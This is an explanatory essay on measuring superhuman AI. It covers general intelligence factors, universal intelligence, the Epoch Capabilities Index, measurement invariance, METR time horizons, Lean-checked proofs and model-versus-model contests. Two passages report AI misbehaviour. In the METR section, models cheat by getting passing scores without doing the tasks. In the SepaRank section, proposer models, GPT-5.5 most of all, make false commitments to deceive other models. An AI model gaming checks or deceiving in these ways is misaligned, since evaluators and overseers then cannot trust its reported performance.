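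*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the figure is typically 40 to 60% for real test batteries. Versions of *g* extracted from independently built batteries correlate with each other at more than 0.95, and *g* also predicts school results and job performance. One number therefore summarises people fairly well, even though about half of the variation lies outside it. Psychologists still dispute what *g* is. It could be a real capacity of the brain, or it could be a by-product of overlap, since tests will correlate if each draws on many small abilities and shares some of them with the others.

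Language models show an even stronger general factor than people do. Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found an average correlation of 0.73 and a general factor that accounted for 66% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Krakauer gets 90%, but from only 19 models and five benchmarks.

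These correlations are high for some mundane reasons. Models don't get tired, so testers can give them hundreds of questions, which makes the scores very reliable and reduces the random error that lowers correlations. When Ilić and Gignac looked only at their six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. Their tests were also more alike than those in a good human battery, and none covered spatial ability. For that reason, they declined to call their factor "artificial general intelligence" and left open whether the models had intelligence or only achievement, like that of a well-drilled student.

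Progress also inflates the general factor. Early models were bad at everything and later ones are good at most things, so scores in a sample that spans several years will correlate strongly even if the abilities have little else in common. When Krakauer removed the linear trend over time, the factor's share fell from 90% to 77%.

Krakauer also suggests that the general factor is weakening as developers train models for particular kinds of reasoning. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those from September 2024 onwards. The second figure comes from only four models, far too few to establish a decline, and when he adds models to a single growing sample, the share stays above 90%. His evidence for hidden specialisation is also weaker than it looks. After subtracting the general factor, he finds that the remainders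 of the benchmark scores are mostly negatively correlated, with a mean of −0.24. But subtracting a nearly equal-weighted total from five scores leaves remainders that must roughly cancel out, which forces their average correlation to about −0.25 whatever the models are like.

The general factor determines how much weight each test gets, but people still have to choose the tests. If most of the tests cover mathematics and coding, the factor will mostly reflect mathematics and coding. The factor also doesn't show whether a model is better than people, because it describes how the members of one group differ from each other, and the studies of language models included no people.

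### Counting every possible task

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to avoid choosing tasks by including all of them. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they define the intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. An environment is anything that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, so it could be a board game, a maze or a stock market. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in μ, on a scale where the total never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The term 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight. Each additional bit halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one that needs 20 bits.

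An agent scores highly if it does well across a huge range of environments, especially simple ones. The definition doesn't mention people, language or any school subject, and scores aren't capped at human level. In principle, it would put a thermostat, a person and a superintelligence on the same scale.

Nobody can calculate the score, however. It covers infinitely many environments, and it requires K, which no algorithm can compute in general. To be sure that a program is the shortest that produces a given environment, one would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of these will still be running however long one waits, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell whether a program will eventually finish.

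Unlimited computing power wouldn't fix a second problem. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so K depends on the choice of reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs. In a world where the only environments are the three tests that A and B took, the shortest programs for mathematics, writing and video games might have 3, 4 and 5 bits on one reference machine. The weights are then in the ratio 4:2:1, and A leads by 76.6 to 68.6. On another machine the lengths might be 5, 4 and 3 bits, so the ratio is 1:2:4 and B leads by 64.3 to 42.7.

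Any reference machine can simulate any other with a program of some fixed length, so switching machines changes every K by at most a constant. Mathematicians therefore often ignore the choice of machine. But the weights are powers of two, so a constant of 100 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about 10^30.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter himself proved that for any computable way of behaving, however stupid, there is a reference machine on which it scores as close to the maximum as one likes. Their construction gives by far the greatest weight to a world in which any departure from that behaviour ends all rewards for ever. If that behaviour is to do nothing, an agent that does nothing collects every reward in this world, and a cleverer agent that explores gets almost nothing. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is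 subjective. The believer and the doubter could still agree on a reference machine, but they would be choosing weights again, in a form that's harder to understand than 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

### Measuring how fast a system learns

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist François Chollet argued that scores like A's 99 in mathematics measure skill rather than intelligence. With enough training data, a developer can give a system almost any level of skill at a known task, so a high score may show only how much training the system had. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

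Chollet's formula roughly divides the difficulty of what a system had to work out by the sum of its priors (the relevant knowledge built into it at the start) and its experience. If two systems start with the same knowledge and become equally good at a new game, one after ten hours of play and the other after 10,000, the first is much more intelligent by this measure. Chollet designed the original ARC-AGI puzzles to test this kind of intelligence, with tasks that a system couldn't have practised and that require only basic concepts such as objects and counting.

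This captures something that a list of exam results misses, and it would favour B, which is better at new games. But a bettor may care about how well an AI performs rather than how much practice it needed. An AI that needed a million times as much practice as a surgeon but then operated more safely than any surgeon would still be superhuman at surgery.

Prior knowledge and experience are also difficult to measure. Before it attempts a new task, a language model has been trained on more text than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes, while a person starts with a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution. Which of them learned more efficiently depends on how one counts the training and the evolution. Chollet's exact definitions of difficulty, priors and experience rely on the same kind of program length that makes universal intelligence impossible to compute. The result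 also depends on the choice of tasks, because Chollet averages efficiency over a specified range of tasks and includes a weight for how much the evaluator values each one.

### Stitching benchmarks together

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, is the closest thing AI has to a general ladder. It is meant to solve the practical problem of benchmark *saturation*, not to define intelligence. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them, so a model from 2020 and one from 2026 may have no useful benchmark in common.

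Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. It comes from item response theory, which exam boards use to compare candidates who have answered different questions. Each model *m* has a capability C, each benchmark *b* has a difficulty D and a slope α, and the predicted score is

score(m, b) = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is the S-shaped function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. If a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. The slope determines how sharply the benchmark separates models near that level. If every benchmark had the same slope, this would be Elo's formula in different units, with a benchmark in place of the opponent.

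Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings of model and benchmark. A computer adjusts the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predictions match the scores as closely as possible. Models tested on both an easy and a hard benchmark link the two, much as a player who belongs to two Go clubs lets us compare their members.

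The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, so the researchers set them by giving WinoGrande, an old test of reading comprehension, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 (at its high setting) 2.65. That gap in capability can produce a small or large gap in scores, depending on the benchmark. The formula predicts 83% for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5 on WinoGrande, but 6% and 61% on an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 3.

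Epoch AI rescaled the public version of the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 (at its medium setting) scores 150, according to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. These scores are unrelated to IQ, though they look similar. A copy of the index's documentation lists 41 component benchmarks, and Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering.

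The method predicts benchmark scores surprisingly well. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, its predictions account for about 81% of the variation on average. Capability also correlates with a different measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete at a given success rate. A straight line relating capability to the logarithm of the time horizon accounts for 85% of the variation.

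Ho and colleagues admit that one number can't fully describe a model, and they chose it for simplicity. Under their formula, a more capable model must score higher on every benchmark. A and B don't fit this formula, because A is better at mathematics and B is better at video games, so the computer can only find the compromise with the smallest total error. Real models don't fit it exactly either. Anthropic's Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tend to show the reverse.

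The choice of benchmarks matters here as it did for the general factor. The forum essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that if Epoch adds a batch of hard coding benchmarks, models that are good at coding will rise partly because the scale now favours them. Benchmark designers tend to write tests for whatever current models are just beginning to do, so this bias is unlikely to be random. When Epoch AI launched the index, it said it planned to let users who disagreed with its choice of benchmarks select their own, whereas a Go player can't change how territory is counted after disliking the result.

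The essay also questions the distances on the scale. The S-shaped function determines how many units of capability separate a score of 50% from one of 88%. Other functions would fit the data about as well but space the models differently. This is a minor problem for a bet, because the order of the models would barely change, and the bettors need to know who is ahead more than they need to know the size of the lead.

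A much bigger problem for the example bet is that the index includes no human scores. Epoch AI calls an ECI value on its own "an abstract number". No value marks human-level AI, let alone superhuman AI, so a criterion of "ECI above 200" would measure progress since GPT-5 without comparing AI with people. The time horizon reflects human performance only indirectly, through how long people take to complete tasks, most of which involve software.

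Researchers can place people on the scale by treating them as if they were models. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* did this to give the scores a real-world anchor. But most people easily solve the visual puzzles in the early versions of ARC-AGI and do little better than guess on graduate-level science questions, while many models have had the opposite profile. The puzzle results would raise a person's estimated capability, and the science results would lower it. Researchers must either leave out one kind of benchmark or accept a compromise that fits neither kind, and that choice largely determines whether AI appears to have passed us.

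### Why a model's IQ may not mean what a person's does

An IQ test might not measure the same thing in the AI of 2036 as it does in people, although it would be a simpler option and has decades of human results for comparison. Sühr and colleagues compare this to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero wouldn't mean that the robot had died.

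The technical name for the missing condition is *measurement invariance*. Let ξ be the latent trait that a test is supposed to measure and X the test result. A test is invariant between two groups if people or systems with the same ξ have the same chances of each result, whichever group they belong to:

F(X | ξ, group) = F(X | ξ)

where F is the probability distribution of results. In the simplest model, the score on one question is a baseline, plus ξ multiplied by a "loading" that reflects how strongly the question depends on the trait, plus noise. Invariance then requires the baseline, loading and noise to be the same in both groups.

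Suppose the score on a test is 50 + 10ξ for people, where ξ is the trait the test is meant to measure, but 70 + 10ξ for models because their training data contained similar questions. A score of 90 then indicates a ξ of 4 in a person but only 2 in a model. If the loading (here 10) also differs, the same improvement in ξ produces different gains in the two groups. In the worst case, models don't have the trait the test measures, so the score has no meaning for them.

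Researchers can check for invariance by collecting answers from many people and many models, estimating the baselines and loadings separately for each group, and testing whether they differ. Sühr and colleagues argue that most studies compare scores without doing this check. They want researchers to stop interpreting human tests as evidence of human-like traits in AI and to develop tests for AI instead. They add that invariance may fail even between two models, for instance if a developer has fine-tuned one of them (trained it further) on legal questions. This could raise its score on those questions, but hardly anyone would say that it raised the model's general intelligence.

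The main defence of benchmarks is that they produce stable rankings. When researchers rebuilt the test sets of two image-recognition benchmarks from scratch, the models' accuracies changed but their order stayed the same. Sühr and colleagues accept this and think benchmarks are valuable for ranking models, but they argue that the stability depends on the models having learned from the same data. People and language models have not, so a model that beats people on one version of a test may lose to them on another.

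Part of the objection doesn't apply to every bet. If the believer claims only that AI will outperform people at diagnosing patients, it doesn't matter whether the AI uses the same latent trait as a doctor, provided the diagnoses are correct. Invariance matters when someone uses a test result to predict performance at other things. Psychologists have observed that people with very high IQs tend to learn new jobs quickly, but that doesn't justify predicting the same of a model with the same score.

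IQ is also limited in a more basic way as a measure of superhuman ability, because a score expresses a person's rank in the population. Test designers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15. If scores follow a bell curve, an IQ of about 195 corresponds to one person in eight billion. Above that, there is no one left to rank, so an IQ of 300 would be meaningless for an AI.

### Scales anchored to the whole of humanity

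Even comparisons with "the average human" usually rest on a narrow group, such as students or online workers. An unrelated paper also called *Position* (2025) used a checklist to review 115 human baselines in AI evaluations and found shortcomings in how researchers had collected them. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing such narrow groups with an estimate for the world population.

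They score 18 kinds of ability and knowledge separately instead of adding them up. On each scale, the level of a task depends on how rare it is for a person to succeed:

L = −log_B(p)

where *p* is the share of the world's population that would succeed and B is a base that sets the size of the steps. If B is 10, one person in ten succeeds at level 1, one in a hundred at level 2, and one in a thousand at level 3. If an AI reached level 4 in reasoning and level 2 in social understanding, both numbers would refer to the same eight billion people.

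Nobody has tested the world population, so the researchers started with five public sources of human results, including the PISA school tests and UK Biobank, a large health study. They gave language models each question, the share of test-takers who answered it correctly and a description of those test-takers. They then asked the models to estimate the share for the whole world, allowing for differences in age, schooling, language and health.

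To validate these estimates, they gave language models the results of a subgroup, such as the younger participants, and asked them to estimate the results of everyone who took the test, which were already known. On ICAR, a set of reasoning puzzles, the estimates were wrong by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 for the subgroup's unadjusted results. On TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, the errors were 12 to 16 points. The TIMSS estimates correlated with the true results at about 0.5 to 0.7, while the unadjusted subgroup results correlated at about 0.83, so the adjustment made the estimates worse on this measure. TIMSS is the more relevant case because its participants differ widely from country to country, as the world population does.

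The calibration showed that the steps differ greatly between scales, so comparing raw levels across them would badly mislead. The researchers started with a base of 10 for every scale, but then estimated it at about 5 for knowledge and 32 for volume (how much material a task contains). At those values, about one person in 130 succeeds at level 3 in knowledge, but only one in 33,000 at level 3 in volume. For comprehension the base was close to 1, so the supposedly harder levels were hardly any harder for people.

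If the estimates improve, this approach would give the believer and the doubter the common unit they lack for comparing an AI's strengths and weaknesses with people's. They would still have to decide how to settle the bet from 18 separate numbers. And like IQ, the scale can't measure superhuman ability, which is what the bet is about. With a base of 10, a task that only one living person could do is at about level 9.9, and harder tasks have no human success rate to measure.

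### Is one number good enough?

The choice of weights may matter little in practice. Abilities may correlate so strongly that most reasonable weightings give nearly the same order, and examples like A and B may be rare. Suppose that scores on three tests vary by equal amounts and that each pair correlates at 0.73, the average that Ilić and Gignac found for language models. A total with equal weights and a total with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 will then correlate at 0.98. Even at 0.45, the figure for people, the two totals correlate at 0.95. Ilić and Gignac argue that a strong general factor would justify giving models overall scores. If the bet were about whether the best model of 2036 will be better than the best model of 2026, almost any sensible index could settle it.

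These correlations come from large groups with a wide range of ability, and the totals can still rank two closely matched test-takers at the top differently. More importantly, each correlation was calculated within one group, either people or models. The essay on the missing y-axis suggests that one axis works well within each group because human brains are much alike and so are language models, but that the two axes match each other poorly. In its example, a bat scientist finds humans astonishingly good at vision and terrible at echolocation. A person with 99 in mathematics would rarely get 20 for learning a new video game, so A's profile would be unusual among people. Such lopsided results are common when a model is compared with a person, even if the correlations within each group are high.

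How much the weights matter in 2036 will therefore depend on how uneven AI's abilities still are. If A improved only at video games, from 20 to 60, it would match B's score there, and B would lead overall only if writing had more than 2.9 times the weight of mathematics. The doubter could still propose such weights, but would struggle to find an adjudicator who thought them reasonable.

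## How can anyone test a system that is better than its examiners?

Even if the believer and the doubter agreed on which tests to use and how much each should count, someone would still have to mark the answers. This is simple when the examiner knows more than the candidate. But no human examiner would know more than an AI that surpasses every human, and people may mistake its best answers for errors.

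Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, asks how one would have tested chess programs in 1970. Mac Hack VI, a program of that time, won some tournaments but couldn't compete with grandmasters. If grandmasters had graded the moves of Mac Hack and its successors, the grades would have ranked the programs well for decades. By the late 1990s the method would have begun to fail, because the moves grandmasters preferred weren't always the ones that won games. Ten years later the grades would have been meaningless. Chess programs don't have this problem because they can play each other. The results also show how much stronger one program is than another, which a grandmaster who loses every game can't tell.

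A diagnostic program has no opponent to beat, so testers often score it against experts' judgements. Suppose that doctors find cancer in 50 of 1,000 scans, and an AI flags the same 50 and ten more. By the doctors' labels, the AI has made ten errors and the doctors none. But if it turns out a year later that eight of those ten patients had tumours that no doctor could see, the AI made only two errors and the doctors made eight. Manheim doubts that anyone would go back and check.

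### How a test runs out

A test can also fail because its tasks are too easy, even if the marking is correct. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve for how a model's success rate falls as tasks take people longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time.

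In June 2026 METR gave three values for the time horizon of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The value depends on how testers count the runs in which the model cheated by getting a passing score without doing the task as intended. Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, succeeding honestly in four runs, failing in three and cheating in three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if testers discard those runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Only the first figure is below 50%, so the counting rule determines whether the task lies within the model's horizon.

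The rule matters most for the strongest models. If a model completes most of the longest tasks in the set, the curve reaches 50% at a length beyond any task in the set, and a small change in the success rate can change that length a lot. Measuring a horizon of 270 hours directly would require tasks that take a skilled person almost seven working weeks. METR did not regard the three values as robust. If the example bet had set the bar at 100 hours, the believer would have won on one value and lost on the other two.

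### Answers that are easier to check than to find

Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 by hand takes a while, but anyone can check the answer by multiplying 89 by 97. On problems like this, a weak examiner can mark a much stronger candidate. Manheim therefore expected people to recognise superhuman ability in mathematics, for example when an AI could rigorously prove things that humans cannot. The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis by Levent Alpöge and Claude comes close to this.

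Conventional proofs can be very hard to check, even when people write them. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson presented a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* recounts that twelve referees spent four years on it and were still only "99% sure". Hales then began a project to check the proof by machine, which ran from 2003 to 2014. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small piece of software called the kernel does this checking without needing to understand the ideas in the proof.

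However, the kernel confirms only that the code proves the statement written in it. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's Xena blog, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: no natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. For about 38 of those 290, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem.

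Buzzard published the post eight days before Alpöge's announcement and listed four questions to ask of any such proof: whether the formal statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it could be exploiting a flaw in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers all four in the proof's favour. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which Loeffler and Stoll described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves the statement in Mathlib. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. For two of these checkers there is also a formal guarantee that no incorrect argument can get past them,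 assuming that set theory itself is sound.

The existing statement helped a great deal, because it was like a bet's resolution criterion written by neutral experts before either side knew the outcome. In other fields, the hard part can be checking the statement rather than the proof. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of those definitions.

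The Riemann proof has held up since. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to cut it from 17 million lines to about 76,000, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein finished checking the short version a day later (Techno-Science, *Riemann hypothesis*, 2026). A graduate student's claim that the code doesn't prove the hypothesis drew a lot of attention online, but experts still find no error (Singal, *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman*, 2026). The proof also covers a generalised version of the hypothesis, but only for one family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions (unwire.hk, *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題*, 2026).

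Official recognition takes longer. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, the institute's rules require that a proof be published, that mathematicians generally accept it and that at least two years pass after publication. If the example bet depended on a Clay prize, a proof published in 2035 would come too late for the believer to win.

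Mathematicians do not understand the proof yet, either. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that people must be able to grasp a proof and share its ideas, because this lets each mathematician check the result without trusting anyone else. According to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, the mathematician Daniel Litt thinks the proof is very likely correct but says no human understands it. Rubinstein's 265-page account, written with help from several AI models, is still incomplete. This lack of understanding is a serious objection if the purpose of mathematics is to explain, but it matters much less for testing an AI, because the examiner only has to know that the answer is right.

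A proof of a famous open problem allows a direct comparison between an AI system and people, because generations of mathematicians tried the same problem and failed. Alessandro Masullo's rival draft could still weaken the comparison, although TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem* reports that several people using AI have found possible errors in the draft. Open problems are less useful for ranking AI systems. Two systems that both fail get the same result even if their abilities differ widely, and once one system's proof is published, later systems may simply have learned it.

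### Who gets the credit when a human steers?

Alpöge chose the approach. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he built on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a counterpart of the hypothesis in an easier setting. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge says he replaced it with a chain of transformations and Claude worked out its length. He based his account of Claude's part on a machine-written summary and warned that it "might make zero sense".

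Mathematicians describe the partnership differently. Steven Strogatz, quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, compares it to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. Gulf News reports that Nestor Guillen told AFP the exchange showed AI working "more like a tool", and that Brian Conrey, a specialist on the hypothesis, doubted that any human was about to find the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities congratulated Alpöge and did not mention Claude.

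Strogatz and Conrey could both be right. Alpöge and Claude together did something that no person is known to have completed alone, but this doesn't show that Claude could have done it without him. Testing that would require giving Claude the problem without Alpöge's suggestions, though the published proof may now be in the training data of any later model.

An earlier and smaller result is easier to credit to the AI. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann Hypothesis but had improved a related result while trying. Claude offered to write up the findings and recommended that a human number theorist check them. People mainly set the task and examined the answer, so a bet that required the AI to work alone could plausibly have counted this result.

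### Outcomes that the world supplies

Most work doesn't come with a proof, but some of it has consequences that people can observe later. Forecasts are the simplest case. An AI and a person each state the probability that an event will happen by a certain date, and the examiner then only has to check whether it did. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

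Even a forecast needs a resolution criterion to be scored. Before the Riemann announcement, according to Understanding AI, a group of superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) gave a 10% chance that another of the Clay Institute's seven Millennium problems would be solved by the end of 2026. If the proof counts, their squared error is (0.1 − 1)², or 0.81, and a forecaster who said 40% would have an error of 0.36. If the Clay Institute must recognise the solution by then and hasn't, the errors are 0.01 and 0.16.

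One question is also far too few, because unlikely events sometimes happen and a lucky forecaster can beat a good one. Suppose an AI always states the true probability and the best human is always 10 percentage points off. On questions where the true probability is about 50%, the AI's average lead is 0.01 per question, with a standard deviation of about 0.1. The lead would reach two standard errors only after about 400 independent questions. The AI must also answer before the events happen, because its training data may contain the outcomes of past events.

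Forecasts can rank machines and compare them with people, because all of them can answer the same questions and later events determine the correct answers. A machine could do better than the best human forecaster, but chance limits how well anyone can do. For a fair coin, the best possible forecast is 50%, which gives a Brier score of 0.25 on every toss.

Accidents and illnesses work in a similar way. Manheim considers self-driving cars superhumanly safe already because they have fewer accidents than human drivers. But rare events take a long time to count. If people had one serious accident per million miles, a car would have to drive three million miles without one to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was lower. To show that it was ten times safer, it would need 30 million accident-free miles. The results also cover only the conditions in which people let the car drive. Manheim points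 out that we can't tell from cars that obey the speed limit whether they would stay safer than people at much higher speeds.

His hardest case is medical treatment. Doctors can eventually find out whether a patient had cancer, but they can't find out whether a treatment works unless somebody uses it. If an AI prescribes a drug that doctors believe will do harm, they will refuse to use it, and nobody will learn whether the AI was right. A randomised trial, in which chance decides whether a patient gets the AI's plan or the doctors', would settle the question. But researchers would struggle to get permission for a trial in the cases where the AI disagreed most with the doctors.

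### Contests between models

Chess programs can be tested without an examiner by playing each other, and AI models could try something similar by setting each other questions. If two models took turns, though, someone would still have to decide which answers were right. A model could also win unfairly, just by having information its opponent lacks. For example, it could ask its opponent to guess a secret number, or multiply two enormous primes and ask for the factors.

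In 2026, Han and colleagues proposed SepaRank, a contest that has no judge. One model, the proposer, writes a yes-or-no question and secretly commits to an answer. Other models, the solvers, each state the probability that the proposer committed to "yes", and their penalty is the Brier score against that commitment. The proposer scores higher when the solvers' probabilities are more spread out, so it needs a question that some models can answer and others can't, such as whether France shares a land border with Brazil (it does, in French Guiana).

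If two solvers say 90% and three say 10%, the variance of their answers is about 0.15. If the question is about a secret number, sensible solvers all say 50%, so the variance is zero and the proposer scores nothing. Each model's total combines its scores as a proposer and as a solver.

Han and colleagues tested 11 models from five providers. The models played ten 20-round games with ordinary questions, and another ten in which the solvers had to predict a computer program's output. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 took the top two places in both versions, and GPT-4o-mini came last. Scores correlated at 0.94 with the models' average on other benchmarks. For individual benchmarks, the correlation ranged from 0.95 on WinoGrande, the reading test that anchors Epoch AI's scale, to 0.61 on GSM-Symbolic, a test of school mathematics. In a variant that let the models reason first, scores correlated at 0.95 with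 a general factor extracted from the benchmarks.

Such figures are less impressive for a group that includes both GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.5, because almost any reasonable test would separate those two. Eleven models are also too few to estimate the correlations precisely. In the main trial the models used as little reasoning as their settings allowed, which may explain why Kimi K2.7 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did unexpectedly badly.

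The rules don't require the proposer to tell the truth. In the games with programs, 87% of commitments matched what the program returned, but the false ones earned proposers 2.4 times as much. A false commitment probably splits the solvers into those who work out the correct answer and those who expect a trick. GPT-5.5, the top scorer, was also the least honest proposer and alternated between true and false commitments on the same type of question. Claude Opus 4.8 made true commitments 97.5% of the time and placed lower than expected in these games, though Han and colleagues attribute this mainly to the helpful comments it wrote in its programs. A SepaRank score therefore mixes knowledge with skill at deceiving other models and at predicting when they will deceive.

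The contest, as Han and colleagues ran it, only ranks machines against each other. People could join as proposers and solvers, just as AlphaGo's Elo ratings included its games against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol. But then an AI could beat the human players by guessing how other AIs behave, and the doubter could reasonably say that this wasn't the ability they had bet on.

### Puzzles built from their solutions

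An examiner can also set a puzzle that it couldn't solve, if it starts from the solution. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) uses this idea to test for "supraintelligence", meaning ability beyond that of current AI models and of the people who write tests. A language model starts with a rule and produces a sequence from it. The candidate sees the first few terms and has to continue the sequence. For example, the rule "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy" produces a sequence that begins Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro.

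The difficulty of a puzzle, in bits, is

*Kt* = *c* + log₂ τ

where *c* measures how unexpected the rule is to a reference language model that has seen the visible terms, and τ is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that the model uses in carrying out the rule. If the reference model gives the wording of the rule a probability of 1 in 1,024, then *c* is 10 bits. If carrying out the rule takes 256 tokens, log₂ τ adds 8, for a total of 18. Each additional bit doubles the work of finding the rule by systematic search. Strictly, *Kt* uses the cheapest rule that works, and Hernández-Orallo has a language model look for cheaper wordings because trying every possibility would take far too long.

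A puzzle must also have only one reasonable answer. The series *a*, *b*, *b*, *c*, *c* has two, because the next term is *c* if the *n*th letter appears *n* times, but *d* if *a* appears once and every later letter appears twice. Both rules are about equally simple, so the examiner would have to show more terms.

Hernández-Orallo gave the puzzles to twelve language models. Success fell as the number of bits rose, with a correlation of −0.79, and the models' abilities correlated at 0.76 with the Epoch Capabilities Index. A reference model with 14 billion parameters, which can run on modest hardware, was enough to rate the puzzles. The verified puzzles extended about 190 bits beyond the ability of the strongest of the twelve, so this test should stay hard enough for much longer than METR's.

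The ratings in that range are the least certain. The correlation of −0.79 comes from puzzles that at least some models could solve, and nobody can yet check whether the unsolved ones are as hard as their ratings imply. If the search missed a simpler rule, a puzzle is easier than its number of bits suggests. The ratings also still depend on the choice of reference machine, which made universal intelligence subjective, although a model trained on human writing is a less arbitrary choice than an abstract computer.

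So far the results rank only machines. The scale could also compare machines with people, and unlike IQ it can extend beyond the best human, because it measures the difficulty of the puzzles and not the candidate's rank in a population. The believer and the doubter could give the same test to the best human puzzle-solvers and the best AI of 2036 and see which solved harder puzzles. That would settle which is better at finding patterns in sequences, but the bettors would still have to agree on how much else "superhuman AI" includes.

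## Which existing systems already count as superhuman?

If the example bet came due today, in December 2026, the believer would win under a definition that requires AI to beat every human at only one task, but lose under one that requires it to beat the best specialist in every field. Most proposed definitions lie between these two. Several only measure whether AI has caught up with people, so a system far beyond us would get the same top score as one that had just matched us.

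### Better than everyone at one task

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the *Levels of AGI* framework, which rates an AI's performance separately from its generality. As Kasirzadeh and Gabriel summarise in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a "Competent" system reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" the 90th and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms all humans. Because the percentiles refer only to people who have the skill, a Go program could beat most of the world's population, who can't play at all, and still fall short of Competent.

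*Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the framework's table, which lists three systems as superhuman at a narrow task: the chess program Stockfish, DeepMind's AlphaZero, and AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. The table puts Deep Blue and AlphaGo one level lower, at Virtuoso. But *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) uses the same framework and rates AlphaGo superhuman. The disagreement may be over whether a player that sometimes loses can "outperform all humans". Deep Blue lost a game to Kasparov in 1997, AlphaGo lost one to Lee Sedol, and KataGo still loses to people who have learned the ring attack.

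Nobody can work out a protein's shape by reading its sequence, so testers score AlphaFold's predictions against shapes that laboratories have measured by experiment, rather than against human predictions. AlphaFold is therefore far better than any person who has only the sequence, but no better than a person who has a laboratory and a few months to measure the shape.

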